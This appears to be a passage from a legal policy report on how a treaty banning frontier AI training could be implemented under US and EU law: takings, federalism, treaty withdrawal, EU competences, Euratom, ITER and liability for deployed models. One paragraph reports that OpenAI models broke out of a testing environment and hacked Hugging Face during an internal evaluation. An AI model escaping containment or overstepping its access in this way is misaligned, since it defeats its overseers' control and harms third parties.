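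An AI statute could work in the same way. Suppose the treaty body lowers the limit from 10^24 to 5×10^23 FLOP. The Commerce Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether models trained with an amount of compute between the two limits could now do what the old limit was meant to prevent. If so, the Secretary would publish the lower limit, and it would apply to training runs that started more than 30 days later. Congress would set a floor, perhaps 10^22 FLOP, and the Secretary could not go below it without a new vote in Congress. Companies could challenge the decision in court, but the limit would apply in the meantime.

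Congress would have to write this timetable into the statute, because ordinary rulemaking, which requires public notice and comment, can take a year or more. Mark and Scher consider such procedures the largest obstacle to AI licensing. The other members would also have to accept that the Secretary might refuse. If she did, the United States would breach the treaty, but if she had no power to refuse, a court might strike down the entire arrangement.

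### Whether the government must pay the companies

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts apply it differently to laws that restrict how owners use their property than to laws that make them hand something over.

*Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) is the starting point for deciding whether the government must compensate owners when it restricts the use of their property. The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build a tower above it. The Supreme Court weighed the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action, and held that the city owed nothing. A separate rule requires compensation when a regulation eliminates all economic use of property, though judges disagree about whether it applies to anything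 except land.

The leading case on surrender is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Under a scheme to support prices, raisin growers had to give the government part of their crop, 47% in one year. The Court held that this was a taking, just as seizing a house would be. It acknowledged that a limit on production might cost growers as much and still require no payment.

Investors value a hypothetical AI company at $40 billion, of which $25 billion is for its prospect of building future frontier models, $10 billion is for the weights of its existing models, and $5 billion is for its chips and everything else.

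If an AI company were worth $40 billion and $25 billion of that depended on future frontier training runs, a ban on those runs would destroy 62.5% of its value. The company could still sell access to its existing models and use or rent out its chips. Courts have refused compensation for proportionally larger losses. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that had cut the value of one owner's land from $800,000 to $60,000. After years of public debate about limits on AI, the company would also have trouble claiming that it never expected regulation, so it would probably receive no compensation.

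If the government instead let the company train models but required it to transfer its existing weights to the international developer and delete its own copies, the company would lose $10 billion, only a quarter of its value. The government would probably still have to pay the full $10 billion, because it would have taken the property for somebody else to use. If the company also had to hand over its chips, its claim would be almost identical to the raisin growers'.

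*Horne* concerned physical goods, but Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secrets can also be property under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), and that secrecy is often the only legal protection AI companies have. Copyright does not cover weights, because they come from a mathematical process with no human author, and patents fit them badly. A company that kept a copy after the transfer might therefore still have a claim for the lost secret, unless anyone could already download the weights.

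A monopoly complicates the takings analysis of the ban. When the city closed the brickyard, the neighbours got cleaner air and no rival brickyard opened under city protection. Here the government would close the companies' business and reserve it for a body in which the government had a share. The companies' lawyers would argue that the character of the action is a transfer, whatever the statute calls it. They might also complain of unequal treatment, but Mark and Scher think such challenges to restrictions on releasing models are unlikely to succeed. In 1873 the Supreme Court also let Louisiana give one company the slaughterhouse business in New Orleans.

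Governments may sometimes destroy dangerous property without paying for it. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to have owners' cedar trees cut down because they carried a disease that was killing apple orchards. The case would support an order to delete a dangerous model, but hardly an order to give it to the international developer, because the transfer would show that the model was still worth having.

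The order of events could change the compensation owed by billions of dollars. If Congress first banned companies from selling their model weights and demanded the weights a year later, the government would argue that the weights had become almost worthless. When courts set compensation, they normally ignore a fall in value caused by the government's own project, so the companies would argue that the sales ban and the transfer were a single project.

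Musser advises giving companies a way to claim compensation. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, partly because the law provided no such procedure. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system in which an arbitrator valued the secrets first. A similar tribunal for AI would let transfers go ahead while the parties argued about the price.

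There is little case law on AI itself. Elon Musk's company xAI claimed that a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data was an unconstitutional taking of its trade secrets. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law, because xAI had not shown that the summaries threatened any trade secret. The company appealed.

### What the states can be made to do

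State police could make a training ban easier to enforce by looking for hidden clusters, but Congress cannot order them to. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that local police check the backgrounds of people buying handguns, because the federal government may not conscript state officers to run its programmes. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it extended this principle, holding that Congress could not forbid states to legalise sports betting.

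Texas could therefore decline to pass a training offence, or repeal one it had already passed. The example treaty makes no allowance for this, and other members would still hold the United States responsible. Whether a treaty could override the rule in *Printz* is unsettled, but *Medellín* gives reason to doubt it, since a president and an international court together could not make Texas reopen a murder case.

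Federal law can override the states by regulating people directly. If Texas passed a law welcoming frontier laboratories, the federal offence would still apply there, just as federal cannabis law applied in California. A general rule can also cover states as owners of chips, so a state university with 500 H100s would have to register them like any company. Congress may offer states money to help, as long as the offer is not so large that they have no real choice.

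Federal cannabis law is hard to enforce without state help because there are too few federal agents to pursue every grower in the many states that have legalised the drug. Frontier AI training would be easier to police. Perhaps several dozen organisations have enough chips for it, so the FBI and a federal inspectorate could probably manage without local help. Hidden clusters of a hundred chips would be harder to police, but investigators could get most of the evidence from electricity companies, which Congress can order to report unusual demand. In *Printz*, the Supreme Court left open whether Congress can demand similar reports from state officials.

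The Trump administration also wants federal law to override state law, but for a different purpose. Its National Policy Framework of March 2026 asks Congress for a single national policy on AI. *Constitutional Collision* (2026), an article by the law firm MBHB, predicts that a statute pursuing all of the framework's goals would face a series of constitutional challenges. A narrow ban on frontier training would be open to fewer challenges, and it could leave state laws on the use of AI in place.

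### Leaving the treaty

The Constitution explains how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. On 7 January 2026 Trump withdrew the United States from more than 60 international agreements and organisations, including the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, conclude that his withdrawal from the convention will probably stand. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's exit from a defence treaty with Taiwan without deciding who has the power to end a treaty. A lower court did the same in 2002, when members of Congress challenged George W. Bush's exit from a missile treaty with Russia.

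The Restatement, an influential summary of American law by senior lawyers, says that a president may withdraw from a treaty if international law allows it and Congress has not already limited the power. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, disagrees. Under his "mirror image rule", leaving would require the same kind of approval as joining. No court has adopted the rule. In 2019 Congress passed a milder restriction, requiring four months' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights. Trump's Justice Department said the law interfered with the president's exclusive powers.

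The example treaty has no withdrawal clause, so under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a member normally could not leave unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A president who withdrew the United States anyway would exceed the power that the Restatement describes, but an American court would probably still refuse to hear a challenge.

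Withdrawing from a treaty does not repeal the statute that implements it. If the United States left the Chemical Weapons Convention, section 229 would remain in force, because only Congress can repeal it. A defendant could argue that an AI ban resting solely on the treaty power lost its constitutional basis when the treaty stopped binding the country, but withdrawal would not affect the validity of a ban resting on the commerce power.

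The remaining law would bar American companies from training above the limit while still exempting the international developer, which would no longer have American participation. Other countries' companies would face the same ban only while their governments stayed in the treaty. A president who wanted American firms to resume training could tell prosecutors not to enforce the ban, as Trump did with the TikTok law. Firms that resumed would still risk prosecution, because the government usually has five years to bring charges and the next president could change the policy.

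Congress could specify in the statute whether the ban would survive US withdrawal from the treaty. If the ban ended automatically on withdrawal, a president acting alone could let frontier training resume in the United States. If it had no end date, American firms could remain bound by it after every other country had left the treaty. A compromise would keep the ban in force for a year after withdrawal and then let it expire unless Congress renewed it.

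Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a clause that lets members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He studies an agreement with a general limit on computation and no exclusive developer. He bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre large enough for a training run at the limit. Developers have finished such data centres in as little as four months, so members would have time to respond. The notice period is shorter than in roughly 70% of the 86 agreements in a study he cites.

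Four months' notice would protect the other members much less if the United States were leaving, because American companies already own the data centres needed for a large training run. They could prepare the data and software during the notice period and finish a run above the example treaty's limit within days of the period ending. The American statute's one-year delay would give the other members more time, provided that the president enforced it.

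## Who may implement the treaty in the European Union

France and Germany may not be able to decide by themselves whether to join the example treaty, as the United States can, because the 27 members of the European Union (EU) have transferred some of their lawmaking and treaty-making powers to the EU. The EU has only the powers, called "competences", that its members gave it in its founding treaties. This principle is called conferral.

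| Type of power | Who may act | Example under the example treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive | Only the Union, unless it authorises members to act | Exports of AI chips from the Union |
| Shared | Both, but members only as far as the Union has not acted | Rules for companies that train or sell AI models |
| Reserved | Only the members | Chip clusters on army bases |

On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a non-binding resolution that calls, among many other things, for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). Three weeks earlier, lawmakers broadly supported cooperation with the United States and China but disagreed about how far to regulate AI themselves (Soares 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

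### Who could sign

Around 1970 European governments were negotiating ERTA, an agreement on lorry drivers' working hours. The European Community, the Union's predecessor, already had a regulation on the subject. In 1971 the Court of Justice, the highest court for EU law, ruled that once the Community has common rules, its members may not make agreements with other countries that affect those rules, whether separately or together. Otherwise each member could promise other countries something different, and the same rules would no longer apply across the Community.

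Article 3(2) of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU) now contains this principle. The Union alone may conclude an agreement to the extent that this "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The same applies where an EU law provides for the agreement, or where the Union needs the agreement to use its internal powers. The think tank Institut Delors (2025), writing about energy policy, notes that the Court requires a specific comparison of each agreement with the EU law in force.

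The Union made that comparison for the first binding international treaty on AI, a convention on AI and human rights drawn up by the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the European Commission, the Union's executive, reasoned that the convention and the EU's AI Act cover the same people and activities and both leave out research, defence and national security. It concluded that joining the convention could affect the Act, so only the Union could join. The Commission also used the Act's main legal basis, Article 114 TFEU, for the signature.

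The Council of the European Union, in which the member governments vote, agreed but was slightly more cautious, writing in its *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) that the two texts coincide "to a large extent". The Union signed on 5 September 2024. The European Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Union ratified on 15 May.

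In September the convention was still not in force and only the Union had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. Because the Union claims sole power to join, its 27 members cannot supply those three, so they must come from the Council's other 19 states. Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 14 of the 19 as signatories. A treaty on frontier training should count the Union's ratification as 27, or it could face the same delay.

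Votes in the treaty body are also at stake. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved ratification, says the Union will seek 27 votes at the convention's meetings and that, if it fails, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside it. The United States and China would have reason to resist 27 European votes on the international developer's board.

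The argument that only the EU has power over the example treaty starts with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models have extra duties, but the Act does not forbid anyone to train one. The example treaty would clearly affect the EU's common rules, because it would stop companies from making any more of these systemic-risk models and leave the international developer as almost the only future provider the rules govern.

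The argument against this is that the AI Act overlaps less with the treaty than it did with the convention. The Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, and it exempts military systems, whereas the example treaty restricts training itself and covers army bases. A company that trained a model with 3×10^24 FLOP and never released it might have no duties under the Act but would breach the treaty. The Council of the European Union also wrote in its 2026 decision that it would assess later AI agreements one by one.

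The treaty would most likely be a mixed agreement, which both the Union and its members join. The Commission argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) that the Union could conclude a trade agreement with Singapore alone. In 2017 the Court accepted this for most of the text, but held that the members had to take part because the agreement included rules on some kinds of investment and on tribunals for investors. The Union then split the agreement in two, and the trade part took effect in 2019 without needing approval from national parliaments.

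Splitting the example treaty would be risky because, if the rules for companies took effect first, European firms would have to stop frontier training while European armies could continue. But keeping the treaty whole would require every member state to ratify it. In Belgium, regional parliaments also have a say, and in October 2016 the region of Wallonia held up the signing of the Union's trade agreement with Canada.

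The treaty would also need a clause that lets the Union join. The Chemical Weapons Convention admits only states, so the Union is not a party, although all 27 EU members are. For treaties that affect EU law but admit only states, the Council can authorise the members to join in the Union's interest. Before joining, the Union or any member can ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. Asking early would be sensible, because a negative opinion means changing either the agreement or the EU treaties.

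### Which article could support the ban

The Union's power to sign a treaty does not determine which power it would use to enact the ban. The AI Act is based on Article 114, together with an article on data protection. Article 114 lets the Union harmonise national laws to improve the internal market, in which goods and services move freely between members. The Council can usually adopt such laws by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 members representing at least 65% of the Union's population.

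The Court has set limits on this power. In 2000 it annulled a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising, because forbidding advertisements on posters and ashtrays did nothing to help trade between members. In 2004 it upheld a ban on selling snus, a tobacco that users put under the lip, in every member except Sweden, because several members had started to ban such products and different national rules would have obstructed trade. A ban can therefore improve the internal market if it replaces conflicting national laws.

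Suppose Sweden bans training above 10^24 FLOP, Spain licenses it and Ireland does nothing. Developers would move to Ireland and sell their models in Sweden. A common rule would remove the conflict between national laws, so Article 114 could support a ban on frontier training. Opponents could reply that the ban's real aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but the Court has usually accepted a second aim, such as public health, as long as the law also helps the market.

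The monopoly is harder to justify under Article 114 than the snus ban, because the ban applied to every seller, whereas the example treaty lets one developer continue. In 2006 the Court held that Article 114 did not cover a law creating a European form of cooperative, because the law added a new form and left national laws unchanged. The members had correctly used what is now Article 352, which lets the Union pursue an objective of the EU treaties when no other article gives it the power.

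The best approach is for the treaty to create the international developer and for the EU regulation only to ban training and exempt one named body. That might satisfy the Court. Article 352 would be safer in court but much harder to use, because it requires a unanimous Council and the Parliament's consent. Germany's government could vote for such a law only after the German parliament had passed an act allowing it.

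Article 5 of the example treaty, which lets the treaty body lower the limit, would cause less trouble in the Union than in the United States. The Court held in 1990 that decisions of a council set up by an agreement with Turkey were part of Community law and that people could rely on some of them in national courts. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission could lower a training limit the same way, but not within 30 days.

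Article 207 gives the Union exclusive power over trade with other countries. The Court has held that this covers export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, even when a government imposes them for security reasons. The Union could therefore track AI chips that leave Europe, and a member state could not promise this on its own. But Article 207 does not cover a ban on AI training inside Europe, because such training is not trade. It also forbids the Union to use a trade agreement to get around the limits on its internal powers.

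Criminal law would need a separate directive, an EU law that sets a goal and leaves each member state to pass its own legislation. Article 83 offers two routes. The first covers listed serious cross-border crimes, such as terrorism, arms trafficking and computer crime. Illegal training is not listed, and adding it would require a unanimous vote in the Council, which last extended the list in 2022 to cover breaches of EU sanctions. The second allows minimum criminal rules where they are essential to enforce a policy the Union has already harmonised. It fits better because the Union would have harmonised the ban first.

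Even then the Union could not send anyone to prison under its own law. It could issue a directive requiring members to set their maximum sentence at or above a certain length, and they usually get about two years to comply. A government that thought the directive would damage its criminal justice system could suspend the talks, although nine or more other members could then go ahead without it. Denmark takes no part in EU criminal law, so it would have to write its offence directly from the treaty. Ireland chooses case by case whether to take part. The Union could impose fines sooner, since a regulation applies in every member state without national legislation.

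### What members can keep out as national security

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act therefore exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever sells or uses them. For the same reason, the Council told the Commission not to discuss national security at the AI convention's meetings. So the Union could not promise inspections of French or Polish army bases. Each member state would have to make that promise itself, which is another reason to expect a mixed agreement.

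Governments have tried to apply Article 4(2) more broadly. British law let the security agencies collect phone and internet records in bulk from telecommunications companies, and the British government argued that EU law did not apply. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Privacy International* (2020) because the measure placed duties on companies regulated by an EU privacy directive, and a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security.

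On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court ruled on French and Belgian laws that made companies keep records about all their customers. It allowed such orders only while a member state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. Orders must also have a time limit and be open to review by a court or independent body. The directive does not cover what a state does with its own equipment and without involving companies.

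A defence ministry that trained a model on its own chips would probably be outside EU law. If the ministry instead ordered a cloud company to set aside 10,000 chips, the company would be carrying out a state order, as the telecommunications companies were. The two rulings suggest that the Court would at least examine the order. An EU training ban might still not cover defence contractors, because the rulings interpret a single privacy directive and the AI Act's exemption, Article 2(3), covers private firms too. Legislators who wanted to include contractors would have to say so and leave that exemption out of the new law.

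Article 346 TFEU has a narrower exception, which lets a member take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in making or trading arms. In 2008 the Court refused to let Italy use it to buy helicopters without competition, because the helicopters also had civilian uses. Ordinary AI chips would fail the same test. But Article 346 also lets a member withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security, and a government could use this to leave military clusters out of an EU chip register.

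### Euratom

The Euratom treaty of 1957 is a precedent for giving a common European body exclusive rights over a dangerous technology. It created a separate organisation for nuclear energy, the European Atomic Energy Community, with the same members as the Union. The Community's Supply Agency has the first option to buy nuclear materials produced in the members' territory and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. The Community owns special fissile materials, but companies that lawfully hold them may use them freely.

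The monopoly is less strict in practice than in law. Power companies normally negotiate their own contracts and send them to the agency, which also signs them. The agency has sometimes refused, as in the 1990s, when it blocked a German power company's purchase of cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union to limit dependence on one region. The EU courts upheld that decision. Euratom also does not own materials that members set aside for defence, so France could build its nuclear weapons.

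Euratom has these rights because its founding treaty expressly grants them and every member ratified it. The EU treaties contain nothing similar for AI. Adding an article would settle most of the doubts about Articles 114 and 352, but every member would have to approve it, in some cases by referendum.

Euratom is also the best guide to dividing responsibility for a treaty between the Union and its members. In the 1970s governments negotiated a convention on protecting nuclear materials from theft, and Belgium asked the Court whether the members could join without Euratom. In Ruling 1/78 the Court said they could not, because the convention affected Euratom's supply system, inspections and property. The members also had to join, because they remained responsible for prosecution and extradition.

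The Court added that other countries did not need to know exactly how Europeans divided responsibility, partly because the division could change. Euratom joined the convention in 1991. An AI treaty could divide responsibility in a similar way, with the Union handling the rules on companies and each member handling prosecutions and military sites. The other parties would only have to know that the Union and its members had together accepted every article.

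The ruling is less helpful in a dispute. If inspectors found an undeclared cluster in Portugal, the Portuguese government and the Union might each say that the other was responsible. The treaty should make the Union and its member states jointly responsible unless they publish a division of duties in advance.

### Business freedom and property

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 and property, including intellectual property, in Article 17. It binds the Union at all times and member states when they carry out EU law. Under Article 52, a law may limit these rights if it leaves their core intact, is necessary and serves a recognised public interest.

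An international treaty does not remove this protection. The UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people suspected of financing terrorism, and the Union froze his assets. In 2008 the Court annulled the EU measure as it applied to him, because he had no way to learn the evidence or answer it. If the treaty body listed a company's model as unauthorized, the company would need a real chance to contest the listing before a European court.

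A ban on future training would probably survive a claim based on property rights. In 1979 the Court upheld a temporary Community ban on planting new vines against Liselotte Hauer, a German landowner, because she kept her land and the ban was meant to reduce a wine surplus. The Court also does not treat the prospect of future business as property. Forcing a company to hand its weights to the international developer would be different, because Article 17 requires fair and timely compensation when someone loses their possessions.

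Companies have a better argument based on the freedom to conduct a business. Mistral, the French AI company, could not develop another frontier model, and it could argue that strict licensing would protect the public while restricting companies less. Its main evidence would be the AI Act, which allows large models under supervision. Judges normally leave such choices to legislators unless a measure is manifestly inappropriate, and they allow precautions before scientists have established the size of a risk. The Union would still need evidence that licences were not enough, since it chose supervision in 2024.

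Gambling cases show how judges test a monopoly. Member states may reserve betting to one operator to protect people from addiction, but in 2010 the Court found that Germany's monopoly could not be justified if its operators advertised heavily and the authorities let other gambling expand. If the international developer released new models as fast as companies do now, rivals could similarly argue that the monopoly no longer served safety. These rulings concern national laws that restrict services across borders, so they would apply most directly if a member state imposed the ban alone.

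### Brussels or national police

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the EU's rules on them became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require its provider to reduce a serious risk and order the model off the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

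These powers take effect too late to enforce a training ban. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after it reaches the 10^25 threshold or learns that it will. A training run of the size imagined for the British defence ministry would finish within those two weeks. The AI Office keeps no register of chips, has no power under the Act to enter a data centre, and has no general power to stop a company that sells nothing in Europe from training a model.

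The Commission's competition officials already make surprise visits to companies, with help from national police if a company resists, and Euratom's inspectors have a right of access to nuclear sites. An EU regulation could let AI inspectors enter large civilian clusters on similar terms, and could require the chip register to be run from Brussels. That would suit companies with data centres in several countries, because they would deal with one office.

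National authorities would still have to search for hidden clusters, inspect military ones and prosecute offenders. The Union has its own prosecutor, the European Public Prosecutor's Office, but it deals mainly with fraud against the EU budget and not every member takes part. The members' leaders would have to agree unanimously to extend its work to illegal training. Until then, if someone in Dublin started a training run on machines in Helsinki, Irish and Finnish prosecutors would have to agree on who took the case, and each could charge only the offence passed by their own parliament.

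## Who regulates the international developer's models once they are deployed

A ban on training determines who may build a frontier model, but not whether a hospital in Lyon may use the international developer's finished model, what safeguards the hospital needs, or who pays if the model's advice injures a patient. Without an article on deployment in the example treaty, ordinary national law would govern these questions, except where the developer had legal immunity.

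The MAGIC proposals offer little guidance on this. *Taking control* comes closest, in a line saying that innovation would follow once "world leaders and AI experts" had found it safe and beneficial. That suggests a single international decision, which would interfere with the existing legal duties of medicines agencies, data protection offices and courts.

### Where development ends

Authority over development means deciding whether to start a training run, how to guard the weights and which tests to run before outsiders use the model. Authority over deployment means deciding who may offer the finished model in a country, for which uses and on what conditions. The division is clear at release, but less clear for later changes to the model and the developer's own use of it.

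Suppose a French company uses 10^20 FLOP to adapt a released model to French medical records. Under the training offence drafted earlier, even this small adaptation would be a crime unless the developer authorised it. The developer could therefore control part of deployment by deciding which languages and medical specialities got adapted models. A French regulator could take a faulty model off the market, but only the developer could lawfully retrain it. Members could ease both problems by letting licensed national operators do further training up to a fixed limit, such as the MIRI draft's 10^23 FLOP.

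Some changes to a model need no training, such as connecting it to a hospital's prescription system or publishing its weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, treats a new feature or a release of weights as a "substantial modification" if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. The developer would then have to publish a new report on the model.

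Internal use of models is harder to supervise. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. Two days later, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

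The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, but its emergency powers extend to internal use. An international developer would probably use its best models internally, to write code and help design later models, long before releasing them to outside users such as hospitals. Only the treaty body and the host country would be able to check that internal work.

### Three ways to divide authority

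Members could apply their national law in full. The developer would need the same permissions as any company offering a model in that country, and each national regulator could refuse them. The main argument is that no developer should be the only judge of its own product. Regulators also know local conditions, and voters can replace the government that appoints them. But with a hundred members, the developer might have to answer a hundred sets of questions about the same model, and countries without a capable regulator could get it last.

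Alternatively, the developer's approval could bind every member, so that no country could keep out a model once the developer's board released it. Supporters can point out that the developer has the weights, the test results and the best engineers, and that a model too dangerous for France is probably too dangerous for Chile. Rich and poor members would also get access on the same day. The European Commission similarly approves many medicines for all EU members at once. But the European Medicines Agency assesses medicines that drug companies make, whereas the developer would assess its own models.

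Members could also divide the decision by subject. The developer would certify that a model is secure, stays under control and does not help people build weapons, and national regulators would decide whether it may prescribe drugs, mark exams or assess loan applications. Most questions would then go to people who can answer them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, would create a similar division within the United States by stopping the states from regulating the development of models but letting them regulate what happens from deployment onward.

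Dividing control between the certifier and national regulators works only if people can tell a fault in the model from a fault in its use. If French doctors found that a certified model concealed its mistakes, both the certifier and the medical regulator could claim jurisdiction. A safeguard clause could let France suspend the model for 60 days while the certifier re-examined it. The certifier should also be an office of the treaty body that is independent of the laboratory, for the same reason that Congress separated American nuclear licensing from weapons production in 1974.

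### ITER and French nuclear law

The best precedent for applying national law to an international technical body is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building at Cadarache in southern France. The organization that runs it has immunity from national courts, but Article 14 of its founding treaty, which the European Commission published in 2006 as *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, requires it to follow French law in several fields, including nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing and environmental protection. Under Article 12, immunity does not reduce this duty. In other fields the organization follows its own rules, according to ITER's *Rules and regulations*.

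ITER therefore went through French licensing as a nuclear power station would. In return, France agreed to take responsibility for dismantling the reactor and dealing with its waste, using ITER's money (Poole, 2011, *Safety at ITER*).

The French nuclear safety authority (ASN) set a series of hold points, stages that ITER's builders may not pass without its consent. It set one in November 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*. ITER could not weld together the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel ring that will surround the hot fuel, until it had settled certain safety questions. Engineers consider that weld irreversible.

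ITER applied to pass this point on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to decide. ASN (2022) declined the request in a letter to ITER's director-general dated 25 January 2022. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* reported that the welding surfaces of the two 440-ton sections did not line up after being damaged on the way from South Korea, and that ASN considered the planned concrete shielding inadequate. ASN also wanted proof that the slab under the reactor could carry the finished machine. In its annual report, ASN explained that ITER's documents did not allow it to reach a position and asked for a new file based on the finalised design.

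The halt caused only some of ITER's delays. *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (Nuclear News, 2022) reports that by December 2022 engineers had also found corrosion cracks in the thermal shield's cooling pipes. These would have needed long repairs whatever the regulator decided. ITER's *Tokamak assembly hold point* describes the regulator's requests as a normal part of licensing. Because ITER complied, nobody has tested what France could do if the organization claimed immunity and carried on welding.

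An AI treaty could copy both the list of fields and the hold points. The host country's regulator might have to consent before the developer started its largest runs, and again before it sent weights to the first national operator, since there is no sure way to recover a copy. But ITER's members gave this power to a regulator with decades of experience with reactors, and an accident at Cadarache would mostly harm people in France. No AI regulator has comparable experience, and a failure at a laboratory in Singapore could do most of its damage elsewhere. The other members would want their own inspectors, and might object to one small country being able to stop a project they all relied on.

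CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland, is regulated more loosely than ITER. Under a 2010 agreement with both countries, it applies its own radiation protection rules, and the French and Swiss regulators help check that it meets them. Neither regulator puts it through a full licensing process like ITER's. This arrangement suits a laboratory with two host countries, but it depends more on goodwill than ITER's does.

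Both precedents concern a site. For deployment, the test is what happens to someone a model harms in another country.

### A patient in Lyon

Suppose the developer trains its models in Singapore. A French company, chosen by the government as national operator, runs one of them near Paris and sells hospitals a dosing assistant under its own name. In 2029 a public hospital in Lyon uses the assistant for a patient who takes blood thinners. It recommends ten times the right dose, a doctor accepts the recommendation, and the patient has a severe bleed.

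| Party | Role under the AI Act | Role under the Product Liability Directive | Can the patient sue? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Manufacturer of a component | Not if it is immune |
| French operator | Provider of the AI system | Manufacturer of the product and importer of the component | Yes, without proving fault |
| Hospital | Deployer | None | Yes, under French hospital law |

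A provider under the AI Act is anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. The definition includes public authorities and other bodies, whether or not they charge for the product. The Act exempts international organisations only in some cases of police and judicial cooperation. The international developer would therefore be a provider, and would have to appoint a representative in the Union and tell the operator what the model can and cannot do.

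The operator is the provider of the dosing assistant because it built the model into its own product. For a high-risk medical system, it must manage the risks, pass a conformity assessment before sale and report serious incidents. The hospital, as deployer, must follow the instructions, have competent staff supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These should be the rules in 2029 unless EU lawmakers change them.

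Nobody in this case is an importer under the AI Act. The operator would be one if it sold the developer's own assistant under the developer's name. It would then have to check that the developer had completed the assessment, and refuse to sell the assistant if the developer had not.

Compensation comes from a different law, Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, which covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The patient has to prove a defect, an injury and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Under this directive an importer is anyone who brings a product from outside the Union onto its market, whatever name it carries. The operator is therefore liable both as the manufacturer of the assistant and as the importer of a defective component.

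Much of the evidence would be in Singapore. A French court can order the operator to disclose documents, but could not compel an immune developer to produce its test results. The directive lets the court presume a defect if a defendant withholds evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the patient. An operator could therefore lose a case because its supplier withheld evidence, so it should insist on a right to the documents before signing a contract.

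Legislators could easily miss that the developer's location affects who is liable. If the laboratory were in the Netherlands and the French company merely resold the assistant under the developer's name, the company would be a distributor, not an importer. A distributor normally escapes liability by naming the manufacturer, which in this case would be immune. There could be a similar gap if the hospital rented access directly from the developer's servers in Singapore. The implementing law should therefore require the developer to supply each country through an operator established there, and make that operator liable as if it had made the model.

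The patient could also sue the hospital. In 2000 a defective heated mattress burned a 13-year-old boy during an operation in Besançon. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that French law could hold the public hospital liable without fault, although it had not made the mattress. French courts have yet to decide whether the same rule covers software. Private clinics are normally liable only for their own mistakes. If nobody is liable, a French public fund compensates patients for the most serious medical accidents.

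### The same patient in Chicago

In the United States the patient would rely mainly on state tort law. She could sue the Chicago hospital for malpractice and the American operator for selling a defective product. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case allowed product claims that concerned the app's design to go ahead.

If the assistant counted as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could keep it off the American market, but a 2016 law exempts some software whose recommendations a doctor can check independently. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act if the operator had exaggerated the assistant's accuracy. However, the FTC's statute covers only organisations that work for their own profit or that of their members, and a treaty body could argue that it does neither.

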